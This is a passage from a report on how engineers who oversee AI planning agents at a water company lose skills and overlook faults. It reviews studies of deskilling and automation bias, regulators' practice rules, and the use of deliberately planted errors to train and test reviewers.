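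Among health workers, the rate at which skills fade varies just as much by task. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, skills in managing an emergency airway decline four to six months after training, and skills in keyhole surgery after six to eight months. Skill in inserting a dialysis catheter does not decline until after a year. Most of this research, according to the review, tested novices or recent graduates. An engineer with 15 years of experience has had much more practice, so the published rates may overstate how fast their skills fade.

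Skill loss depends on the type of task, in a pattern that partly fits the cockpit results. The 2025 meta-analysis covers only skills that involve physical movement, so we can learn little about diagnosis from its monthly rates. Tatel also summarises two earlier meta-analyses that included mental tasks. In the first (Arthur and others, 1998), people lost an average of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. In the second (Wang and others, 2013), people lost 0.35 on tasks with high mental and low physical demands, but improved by 0.23 on tasks with low mental and high physical demands.

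Another comparison also suggests that skills with a physical component fade less in the first week. Arthur and others found a loss of about one standard deviation within a week. When Tatel repeated the analysis for accuracy using only skills with a physical component, the loss within a week was 0.13 standard deviations. The two analyses used different sets of studies, so the type of skill may not explain the whole difference.

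In Tatel's data, people retained complex tasks slightly better than simple ones, so the hardest skills do not always fade first. Accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, and occasional use also seemed to slow the loss of accuracy considerably.

That last result matters for reserved execution because approving packages only partly exercises the engineer's skills. The engineer reads plans all day and looks at some readings, so their ability to follow a plan may hardly fade. But they never write a plan from scratch, so that ability is closer to the complete disuse these experiments studied. A sensible first guess is that planning will fade before fault-finding. The company could check this by repeating the tests after three months and again after six, before the average person in these studies had lost half of their accuracy gain.

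### What happened to doctors who used AI

The meta-analyses cover people who stopped doing a task, whereas the duty engineer keeps doing it with a machine's help. The closest field evidence on working with such help comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

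*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk found the result surprising and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

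The study compared different patients at different times, so anything else that changed could have contributed to the fall. Doctors found adenomas much more often in patients aged 60 or over, but for age alone to explain the fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by roughly 25 percentage points. The researchers also still found lower detection after adjusting for age and sex. They could not adjust for everything, and the doctors may have been busier, or the clinics may have sent the patients most likely to have adenomas for examinations with AI. Detection may also have been unusually high in the first period, in which case it would have fallen anyway.

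A similar group of doctors who never received AI would have helped to rule out some of these explanations. Even then, the detection rate could not show whether the doctors had become worse at recognising adenomas or were searching less carefully because they had got used to the machine pointing things out. A doctor who was only searching less carefully could probably recover as soon as someone told them about the problem.

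Okumura and others (2025) followed doctors who used an AI detection tool for three years and found no such decline in their examinations without AI. The study matched more than 4,700 examinations so that the patients were comparable. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved both with and without the tool, while those who started lower neither improved significantly nor declined.

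The editorial calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. That seems too strong, because the study took place at a single centre, none of the doctors were beginners, and the research team included developers of the tool. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could conceal some harm from it. This is the same weakness as in the study by Budzyń and colleagues, except that here it makes AI look better.

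The two studies seem to conflict. The doctors who got worse started with an average rate of 28.4%, which would have put them among the stronger doctors in the three-year study, the group that improved. (The patients may have differed, so the rates might not be comparable.) On this evidence, experienced people can perform somewhat worse on their own after working with AI, but it is far from certain that they will. The water company can't predict which will happen in its own control room. It should at least look at strong and weak engineers separately, since an average over all the doctors in the three-year study would have hidden that only some of them were learning.

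### Losing a skill, never learning it and not trying

Experiments in 2026 had the control groups that the colonoscopy studies lacked, but they lasted minutes instead of years. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second and better controlled of two experiments on fractions, everyone first solved three easy problems alone. One group then worked on 11 problems with GPT-5, which had the solutions and would give them on request, while the other group had no AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems.

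People who had used AI solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, those who had used AI solved 76% and the others 89%. The people who had used AI also gave up more often on the reading questions, skipping 8% compared with 1%. The difference in skipping was smaller for the fractions (10% and 7%) and could be due to chance.

These results can't show skill decay, because nobody forgets how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. Giving up explains part of the gap, but even on the reading questions that people attempted, the AI group got about 83% right and the other group about 90%. The rest of the gap may come from practice, because the group without AI had just worked through the earlier questions alone, while the AI group had an assistant to do it. The researchers also tested people immediately, so the effect might be gone by the next day.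 Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants had less reason to persist than an engineer who might cut off a hospital.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The groups had started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports a similar pattern in a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles. The experiment tested people without AI before and after a phase in which they could request it, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone.

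The participants in Shen and Tamkin's main experiment had no existing skill to lose, because none of the 52 programmers had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half of them could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, a slightly larger gap. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

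The gap was largest for questions about finding errors in code and smallest for questions about reading it. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. This raises a concern about training future reviewers by having them work alongside AI agents, because a reviewer's main job is to find errors.

Recordings of the sessions showed large differences within the AI group. Four programmers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and they finished almost as quickly as those who left everything to the AI. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that people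 who use an assistant can remain able to do the work if they still do the thinking. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of skill with agents, which do not require people to think about what to ask.

An earlier experiment with a much weaker system, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no harm. Beginners who had used an AI code generator did as well as other beginners when working without it a week later, possibly because they had also modified code by hand during their training. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, found mixed results. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions.

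Bainbridge worried that later operators would never acquire the skills the first ones had. This could be a bigger problem for the water company than forgetting, and it is harder to see. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether anyone is forming new ones.

Average test scores can hide the problem too. Suppose 12 experienced engineers score 85% on planning, two retire each year, and their replacements never get beyond 60% because the agents do the planning. The average falls to about 81% after one year and 72.5% after three. None of the engineers has lost any skill, but the falling average makes it look as though they are forgetting how to plan. Refresher courses for the experienced engineers would not help, because the recruits are the ones who need teaching. To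 see this, the company has to track each engineer's scores over time and compare recruits with earlier recruits at the same point in their careers.

The company can separate effort from skill by comparing how engineers do on an announced test, which shows roughly what they can do when they try, with how many planted faults they stop during ordinary shifts. If an engineer still finds nine out of ten mistakes in the test but stops only four out of ten planted faults at work, more training in hydraulics is unlikely to help. The company should first look at the workload, and then at whether the engineer has any reason to check carefully.

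If the score on the announced test has fallen too, the speed of relearning gives a clue to what happened. Tatel describes an early psychologist, Swift, who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then practised again for 11 days. He and other early researchers who tested themselves this way found that they had lost some skill but relearned it faster than they had first learned it. An engineer who is back to the old standard after a few practice plans was probably just rusty. One who needs almost as long as a beginner has either lost much more of the skill or never really had it, and the baseline will show which.

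## Scheduling practice without the AI

An engineer whose planning skills are only rusty might recover after a few practice plans, but it would be safer to practise before the test scores fall. *Unaided practice* means doing the underlying task without AI to keep the skill. This practice takes time away from checking packages, so the water company has to choose exercises that keep the abilities its engineers need.

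### Four ways to practise

| Form of practice | What it keeps | What it costs | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a real change alone | Writing a plan, and finding out what the log leaves out | About 45 minutes a case | Emergencies and rare jobs |
| Reading the network alone for part of each shift | Knowing the current state, and predicting what comes next | About 10 minutes a shift | Writing a full plan |
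| Simulator session | Diagnosing faults and responding to them under pressure | Half a day, plus the work of keeping the simulator current | Faults that nobody has thought of |
| Reconstructing a past case | Diagnosis and prediction | About 30 minutes a case, plus a trainer's preparation | Anything that nobody recorded at the time |

The entries are mostly judgment, based on what each exercise makes people do.

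Planning a real change is the only exercise that includes the unwritten parts of the job, such as finding out that a crew was in the street that morning or remembering that one reservoir refills more slowly than the model predicts. The engineer also gets real feedback by seeing whether the pressure holds that night. But most real changes are routine, and an engineer could plan one every week for years without ever having to plan around a burst main.

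Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual, so staff may welcome the practice more than their employer does. The engineer can't plan a shutdown in ten minutes, but can hide the agents' summaries, read the raw pressures and flows, and write down which valves are shut and what the pressure will be in an hour.

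If a company finds that idea laughable, Bainbridge wrote, it must provide a simulator. How good the simulator has to be depends on the skill. A very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and still pictures can teach people to recognise some faults. To learn to recognise a fault that shows up as a change over time, like the closed valve, people need a simulation that moves. To practise fast, accurate reactions, they need a close copy of the real controls, but a water network usually changes slowly enough that a hydraulic model with a plain screen would probably be enough.

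Trainers can't simulate unknown faults, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies through rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee may not. She also finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. A simulator session that only rehearsed the emergency manual would have the same problem.

In a reconstructed past case, the engineer gets the readings, work orders and requests as they stood at two o'clock on some afternoon last year. They write a diagnosis, a plan and a forecast of the evening's pressure, and only then learn what happened. Hiding the outcome matters because the early signs of a burst main look obvious to anyone who knows that it burst. If the engineer's plan differs from the one the company used, the record can't show whether it would have worked, though the hydraulic model can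 give an estimate. For a case like the closed valve, the trainer would also have to answer the phone as the repair crew.

### What nuclear operators have to do

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators and requires them to retrain regularly and work a minimum number of shifts. Under its rules as of July (eCFR, *Operators' Licenses*, 2026), an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under a colleague's direction before they return, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

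These hours keep people familiar with the plant, but they don't have to include any unaided work. An operator counts as active if they hold a post on the shift crew that requires a licence and carry out its duties, however much of the work is automatic. A duty engineer who works 200 shifts a year, or about 50 a quarter, would meet the same minimum in two weeks of normal work.

The retraining is more demanding. Each operator repeats a requalification programme of at most 24 months and must pass a written exam and a yearly operating test. Operators must also practise whichever of 27 listed operations and faults apply to their plant. They practise 12 of these every year, including startup, shutdown, and loss of coolant or electrical power. They practise the other 15, such as a wrongly positioned control rod or a fault in an automatic control system, every two years. They can use a simulator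 for anything they don't do at the plant itself. If the Commission approves, a plant can replace the standard list with a programme based on an analysis of the job.

A list like this would suit the water company because it keeps rare events in the practice schedule. Under the nuclear rules, a simulator must also model the reactor's most recent fuel load if licence applicants use it to gain their required experience. The water company's practice network should similarly be up to date and include the main that a contractor laid last month.

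The rules describe a cheaper exercise for companies without a simulator. Operators stand at the real control panel and discuss what they would do in an emergency, without touching the controls. Nuclear plants with an approved simulator must use the simulator instead, but a water company could start with these talk-throughs on quiet shifts.

The details may change soon because the Commission is rewriting many of its rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave dates for the final versions through the end of March 2027.

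### What airline pilots are encouraged to do

US regulators have taken a looser approach to manual flying, partly in response to accidents. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, mentions the 2009 crash of a DHC-8 airliner near Buffalo, in which the crew made the wrong control inputs while trying to recover from a stall. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced its draft guidance, it called loss of control in flight a leading cause of accidents and crews' failure to manage the flight path one of the factors.

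An earlier FAA alert, reported in Werfelman's *Maintaining Manual Skills* (2017), urged airlines to encourage manual flying. The FAA still lists its more recent guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), as active, but it does not bind airlines. It notes that pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing, and encourages them to fly whole departures and arrivals manually from time to time, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides when, after considering factors such as weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience.

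The FAA also wants pilots to practise with different combinations of aids switched off. Pilots might keep the automatic throttle but fly without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. The water company could similarly remove one kind of help at a time. In one case the engineer would get the agents' diagnosis but write the plan themselves, and in another they would get neither.

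The FAA recommends unexpected exercises as well as familiar ones, because familiar ones may not show how skilled a pilot is. Its example is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. The FAA also notes that manual-flying errors in accident reports on abnormal events tend to involve poor thinking skills, which matches what Casner and his colleagues found in the simulator.

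The FAA advises airlines against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have validated scientific evidence for the number. A pilot two hours short on the last day of the month might fly by hand in weather better suited to the autopilot. The nuclear rules set a quota for time in the job, which is easy to verify and gives nobody a reason to switch off useful equipment at a bad moment. The water company could avoid the pilot's problem by setting a number of cases per quarter and letting engineers choose the shifts.

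European regulators are more cautious than the FAA about pilots practising with passengers on board. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, also encourages manual flying where feasible. It notes that the FAA suggests extensive manual flight in normal operations, but the European agency asks airlines to assess carefully the conditions under which pilots practise. Airline policies in Europe range from requiring full automation except during takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

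There is little evidence that either industry's rules work. Passing the yearly test shows that a nuclear operator can do those tasks on that day, but it doesn't show that seven shifts a quarter keep people more competent than three would. In aviation, Leonidov counted 73 loss-of-control events from 2010 to 2024, of which 41 involved poor manual flying, slow recognition of the problem or wrong control inputs. These categories mix several failures, and the count doesn't show whether pilots who practised more had fewer accidents. Leonidov acknowledges that the effect of fading skills on accident rates is hard to isolate.

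To get better evidence, EASA suggests that airlines use recorded flight data to see whether manual flying changes the number, size and pattern of deviations from normal precision, and then adjust their policies. The water company's baseline tests serve the same purpose.

### Handing a task back for ten minutes

Practice may also help people stay attentive during the shift. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They steered, managed the fuel and watched an automated system that monitored the engines. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the automation. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The control groups left it automated throughout.

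All the groups were poor at noticing automation failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that could get the task back noticed significantly more failures. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit would have lasted for a whole shift or until the next day.

Skills hardly fade within 40 minutes, so the manual period probably renewed people's attention or reminded them what a healthy engine looked like. That is a good reason to put the engineer's ten minutes in the middle of the shift, but it is little evidence of whether a practice session in March will help in June. If the benefit did end after 40 minutes, maintaining it would take ten minutes out of every 50, or 72 of the 360 minutes available for packages. That is enough time for about three proper checks.

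It probably matters which task people take back. In this experiment, they took back the same task they later had to monitor. By analogy, an engineer who must judge diagnoses should spend the ten minutes working out what is happening in the network, because typing in valve commands exercises a different skill.

Other research is less encouraging. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a 1996 dissertation, tested 30 people on a control task that was automated for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 100% of the time. The share of time affected their performance and situation awareness much less than which steps the computer took over, though it had the most influence on how hard they felt they were working. Dividing the work well between engineer and agents may therefore improve the engineer's understanding more than switching the agents on and off.

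Some researchers have tried to hand work back when a person needs it. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) describes a system that estimated controllers' alertness from brain activity and eye movements, and adjusted the automation to match. The researchers tested it on 14 people. Designers of such systems need to know which signs predict that someone will cope badly when the automation fails, and Griffiths and colleagues note that few studies have examined this within individuals. Until that is clearer, fixed practice times on the rota are simpler, and engineers are less likely to object to them than to having their brain activity monitored.

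### Who pays for the practice

Unaided work is slower, and it may harm the people who depend on it. If an engineer planned 12 real changes a quarter without the AI and got 9% wrong, as the unaided students did in the life-support experiment, about one plan would be faulty. The same number of the agents' packages would contain about 0.12 faulty plans, assuming one serious fault per 100. The people who could lose water pressure have not agreed to take that extra risk so that an engineer can stay in practice. The objection is stronger in medicine, where a doctor practicing unaided might miss a patient's illness.

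One reply is to practise on low-risk cases, as the FAA and EASA both suggest in different ways. For example, a badly timed pump wastes some electricity, and the engineer can correct it within the hour. But engineers who practise only on easy cases will mainly stay good at those.

The engineer could also write a plan in parallel with the agents, without seeing their package, then compare the two and carry out the better one after checking the differences. Similarly, a radiologist can read a scan alone before looking at the AI's marks, so the patient benefits from both readings. If the comparison exposed nine in ten of the engineer's mistakes, the 12 plans would contain about 0.1 faults, roughly as many as the agents' packages. The comparison would miss mistakes that come from a source both the engineer and the agents used, such as the log. Engineers may also try less hard if they know the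 agents will catch their mistakes.

Simulation avoids harm altogether and is the only sensible choice for some tasks. For example, if the agents are much better than people at setting chlorine doses, and a mistake could make a whole district ill, nobody should practise on the real supply. But nothing is at stake in a simulator, so people may be calmer or more careless than they would be on the job.

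Avoiding practice also harms people, although they are harder to identify. If the agents fail for a day and the engineer on duty can no longer plan a shutdown, the whole network is affected. A company should weigh the harm from practice against that risk, even though it can only guess how likely the failure is.

### People who join after the AI

A recruit who joins when the agents are already in use has no existing skill to maintain. In their first quarter, they would see about 1,500 packages and might not write a single plan. They could easily learn what a good package looks like without knowing why the plan works.

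The nuclear rules require licence applicants to have made at least five significant control adjustments that affect the reactor's reactivity or power level, in the plant or on a simulator that copies it. Trainees can operate the real controls if a licensed operator is present and directing them. The five adjustments are a minimum, required in addition to a training programme and an exam, so they don't indicate how many plans make someone competent. The FAA similarly wants pilots to develop the skills for manual flying, including the mental ones, from the start of their training.

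The water company could have recruits spend their first quarter writing plans themselves, without approving any packages. At two changes a shift, each recruit would write about 100 plans in 50 shifts. If each plan took the recruit 90 minutes to write and an experienced engineer 30 minutes to review, the quarter would take 150 hours of the recruit's time and 50 of the reviewer's. These numbers are estimates based on judgment. Before approving packages, the recruit should pass the same tests that the experienced engineers took before the company introduced the agents.

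The agents can still help with teaching. A recruit could ask them why a plan would fail and then write the next one alone, like the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked an AI only about concepts. Past cases are especially useful for recruits, who weren't there for the drought or the big burst their colleagues remember.

The company should start this practice soon, because the best teachers are the engineers who planned the network by hand. If there are 12 of them and two retire each year, the last will leave after six years. By then, the company will need recordings of how they reasoned through difficult cases, and some younger engineers who have planned enough changes to teach others.

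### A quarter of practice for the duty engineer

The schedule below is for an experienced engineer who works 50 eight-hour shifts in a quarter.

| Exercise | Amount per quarter | Hours | Basis for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the network alone in the middle of the shift | 10 minutes in each of 50 shifts | 8.3 | Ten minutes helped attention in an experiment; once a shift is judgment |
| Plan a real, low-risk change alone, then compare it with the agents' plan | 12 cases of 45 minutes | 9 | Judgment |
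| Reconstruct a past case before seeing the outcome | 6 cases of 30 minutes | 3 | Judgment |
| Work in the simulator without the agents | 1 session with 4 scenarios | 4 | Research on skill decay gives some support for a three-month gap; the rest is judgment |
| Total | | 24.3 | |

The engineer would plan a live case about every fourth shift and reconstruct a past case every two weeks. If the company has already decided that engineers should plan three changes every shift, the engineer doesn't need the 12 extra cases.

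Four simulator scenarios a quarter make 16 a year. That is enough to cover 12 events every year and eight more every two years, following the nuclear pattern. The company might practise a burst main, a power cut and a day without the agents every year, and reservoir contamination every two years. The trainer should not announce which scenario is coming.

An engineer who has been away for a whole quarter could spend five shifts beside a colleague before approving packages again. This follows the 40 hours in the nuclear rules, but that precedent is not evidence that 40 is the right number.

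The 24.3 hours are about 6% of the engineer's working time, but the schedule adds slightly less than that to the workload. Each live case takes 45 minutes but replaces a proper check of the agents' package that would have taken 25, so it adds only 20 minutes. In total, the schedule adds 19.3 hours, enough time for about 46 proper checks out of 700 in the quarter.

Losing those 46 checks would let through about 1.5 more faulty packages a year, assuming as before that a proper check stops 90% of serious faults, a quick look stops 10%, and the engineer picks packages to check at random. The practice would make up for this if, without it, the share of serious faults stopped by proper checks would fall below about 85%. A drop of that size seems quite possible after a few years of only approving packages, but nobody has measured it for this kind of work. The calculation leaves out the value of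 having someone who can run the network when the agents are down.

The company can improve on these guesses after the first year. It could have half of its engineers, chosen at random, plan six live cases a quarter while the rest continue with 12, and compare their planning scores after six months. Because the groups are small, it would need to repeat the comparison several times. If the scores remain similar, the company can reduce the number of live cases and return that time to checking packages.

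## Training and testing with deliberately faulty plans

An engineer who practises every week may still approve a bad plan late in a shift, and the water company is unlikely to learn of it from its log. An engineer handles 600 packages over 20 shifts, and about six of them have a serious fault. Even if the company later found all six and saw that the engineer had stopped four of them, the engineer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. In practice the company won't find all six, because a plan that relies on a closed valve may do no visible harm on a night when few people use water.

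Refusals are easier to count but harder to interpret. Suppose 60 of 6,000 packages are seriously faulty, and engineers refuse 90% of those and 2% of the sound ones, which makes about 173 refusals. The next year they refuse 146 of 6,000. The agents could have made half as many serious faults, in which case about three faulty packages got through. The same drop could also occur if the agents were no better and the engineers stopped only 46% of the faulty packages, letting about 32 through. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how often people disagree with an agent, and they warn that a decline may be a sign of growing acquiescence.

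To tell the two cases apart, the company needs packages it already knows are faulty. A *planted error* is a fault that someone deliberately puts into a package to see whether the engineer finds it, with a safeguard that stops it from taking effect. Planted errors can also train people, and the evidence for this use is older.

### Meeting failures in training

In their second life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the approval version of the machine, which carried out its plan once the student confirmed the diagnosis. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

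| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the totals differ by only seven students. A rough 95% interval for the 16-point difference runs from 2 to 30 points. But the students who had encountered a failure also checked more. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had encountered a failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference lasted for the whole two-hour session.

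Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), the first report of this experiment, write that they told all the students that the machine was imperfect and that they should always check its diagnosis. Even with this warning, a fifth of those who had never seen the machine fail followed the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), which Manzey and colleagues summarise, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. They had usually skipped some of the checks, and people who had never seen the machine fail were more likely to skip them.

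People seem to learn quite specific lessons from a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), report on 23 students who trained on ten faults. For about half of the students, the machine failed to raise the alarm for two of the faults. The rest were only told that this could happen. When the machine later missed a fault during the test, 80% of the students who had only been told about missed alarms overlooked the fault too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. At the end of the test, the machine raised the alarm correctly but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The students who had experienced missed alarms had learned to keep looking for faults when there was no alarm, but they had not learned to doubt the machine's diagnoses.

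The same researchers describe an earlier study with the opposite training. People who had been given wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did no more checking when the machine reported no fault. So if the water company planted only wrong commands, its engineers might become good at checking commands but remain just as willing to accept a wrong assumption about a valve.

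The students who had only heard about missed alarms caught up after experiencing one. When the machine missed a second fault, 22% of them overlooked it, about the same as in the trained group. A planted error can teach the same lesson without interrupting anyone's water supply.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The life-support results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two of the 44 students who had met a failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. The experiments lasted only hours, and nobody has shown that meeting a failure in January still makes an engineer check in June, which is a reason to repeat the exercise throughout the year.

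### Three ways to miss a planted error

To find out why some students still followed the wrong advice, Manzey and colleagues stopped the second experiment as soon as each student had decided on the final diagnosis. They asked what the machine had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and what those readings had shown.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened every one but could not correctly say what they had seen. Three of these four reported a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the machine's diagnosis, but the flow was actually much lower. The last student knew about all the contradictory readings but followed the machine anyway and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

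Eleven students are too few to give reliable proportions, but the questions would work just as well in a control room. An engineer who never opened the pressure readings may have had too little time. One who saw the dip but explained it away may believe that the sensor is unreliable or that refusing the plan causes trouble, and a supervisor can ask about both beliefs.

It is harder to fix the problem of engineers who look at a reading but don't notice what it shows. Requiring them to copy each reading into a log may not be enough, because Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It might help more to have engineers write a forecast before opening the reading, such as "about the same on both sides of the valve". They would probably find it harder to overlook a reading that contradicts their forecast than one they only have to copy, though none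 of these experiments tested this.

### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did. The share of the water company's packages that are faulty is also 1%.

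According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one. The highest miss rates it cites for professionals are 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Targets can be even rarer in practice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women for breast screening in North America.

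Bainbridge worried about a different problem, writing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. In the older experiments behind such claims, the signal appeared only briefly. A medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, and a package stays there until the engineer decides, yet people still miss rare targets. Giving the engineer more time may therefore not be enough.

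People miss rare targets partly out of habit. After a long run of images with no target, they sometimes answer "nothing there" faster and move on too soon. Wandering attention may matter more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) used 60 members of the public to compare searches in which 10% or 50% of the images contained a target. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. Casner's airline pilots showed a similar pattern.

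Finding a gun in a picture of a suitcase is different from noticing that a plan depends on an unconfirmed valve, so the effect of rarity could be larger or smaller for packages. Still, these experiments suggest that an engineer who has just approved 80 sound packages in a row is poorly prepared to notice that the next one is faulty.

Planting faults makes them less rare, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that the effect has been hard to reduce. Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including pairing people up and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. In the breast-screening experiment, inserting known targets did no better than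 having two people read each image.

Planted errors are therefore easier to justify as a way to measure performance than as a remedy for people's tendency to miss rare errors. The company could still try giving reviewers eight short sample packages at the start of a shift, four of them faulty, and showing the answer after each.

### How airports test their screeners

Airports have planted errors in routine work for decades. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect something. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes three messages they may see, which tell them that they found a projected image, that they missed one, or that no image was projected. After finding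 a projected threat, the screener has to inspect the bag again without it. If the screener suspected something but no image was projected, someone searches the bag.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough evaluation. It analyses about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, and tests whether the screeners' scores measured anything stable and whether they predicted performance with real objects.

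A screener's score becomes stable only after many test images. The researchers measured this as *reliability*, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between the screeners. When the average detection rate was below 90%, it took roughly 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for comparing groups. If the score has consequences for the individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Averaged over the four years, reaching 0.8 took 214 images per screener and reaching 0.9 took 481.

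The scores predicted performance with real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people working for the airport tried to smuggle prohibited items past the screeners, who found 79% of the items. When a screener's projection score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the item were about 46% higher. A screener one standard deviation above average would therefore find roughly 85% of the items, compared with 79% for an average screener. But screeners found a larger share of the projected items than of the smuggled ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

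Detection rates also rose during the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images; the data don't show which. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the test distinguished less well between them, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. The water company should likewise replace planted errors that everyone catches.

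### Planted errors in the work of AI

Several recent AI trials used the same idea for research. In the trial in Pakistan and the trial of traffic-light ratings, researchers put deliberate errors into three of six medical cases. Ghosh and colleagues put them into three of five writing plans. Anthropic's vendor replaced one permission request per session with a dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers refused it.

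When half of the cases contain an error, people probably become more alert. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) notes that adding extra cancers may have made the people reading the scans more vigilant, so the rate at which they corrected errors should not be used as an estimate for ordinary screening. Comparisons between groups in such studies can still be sound.

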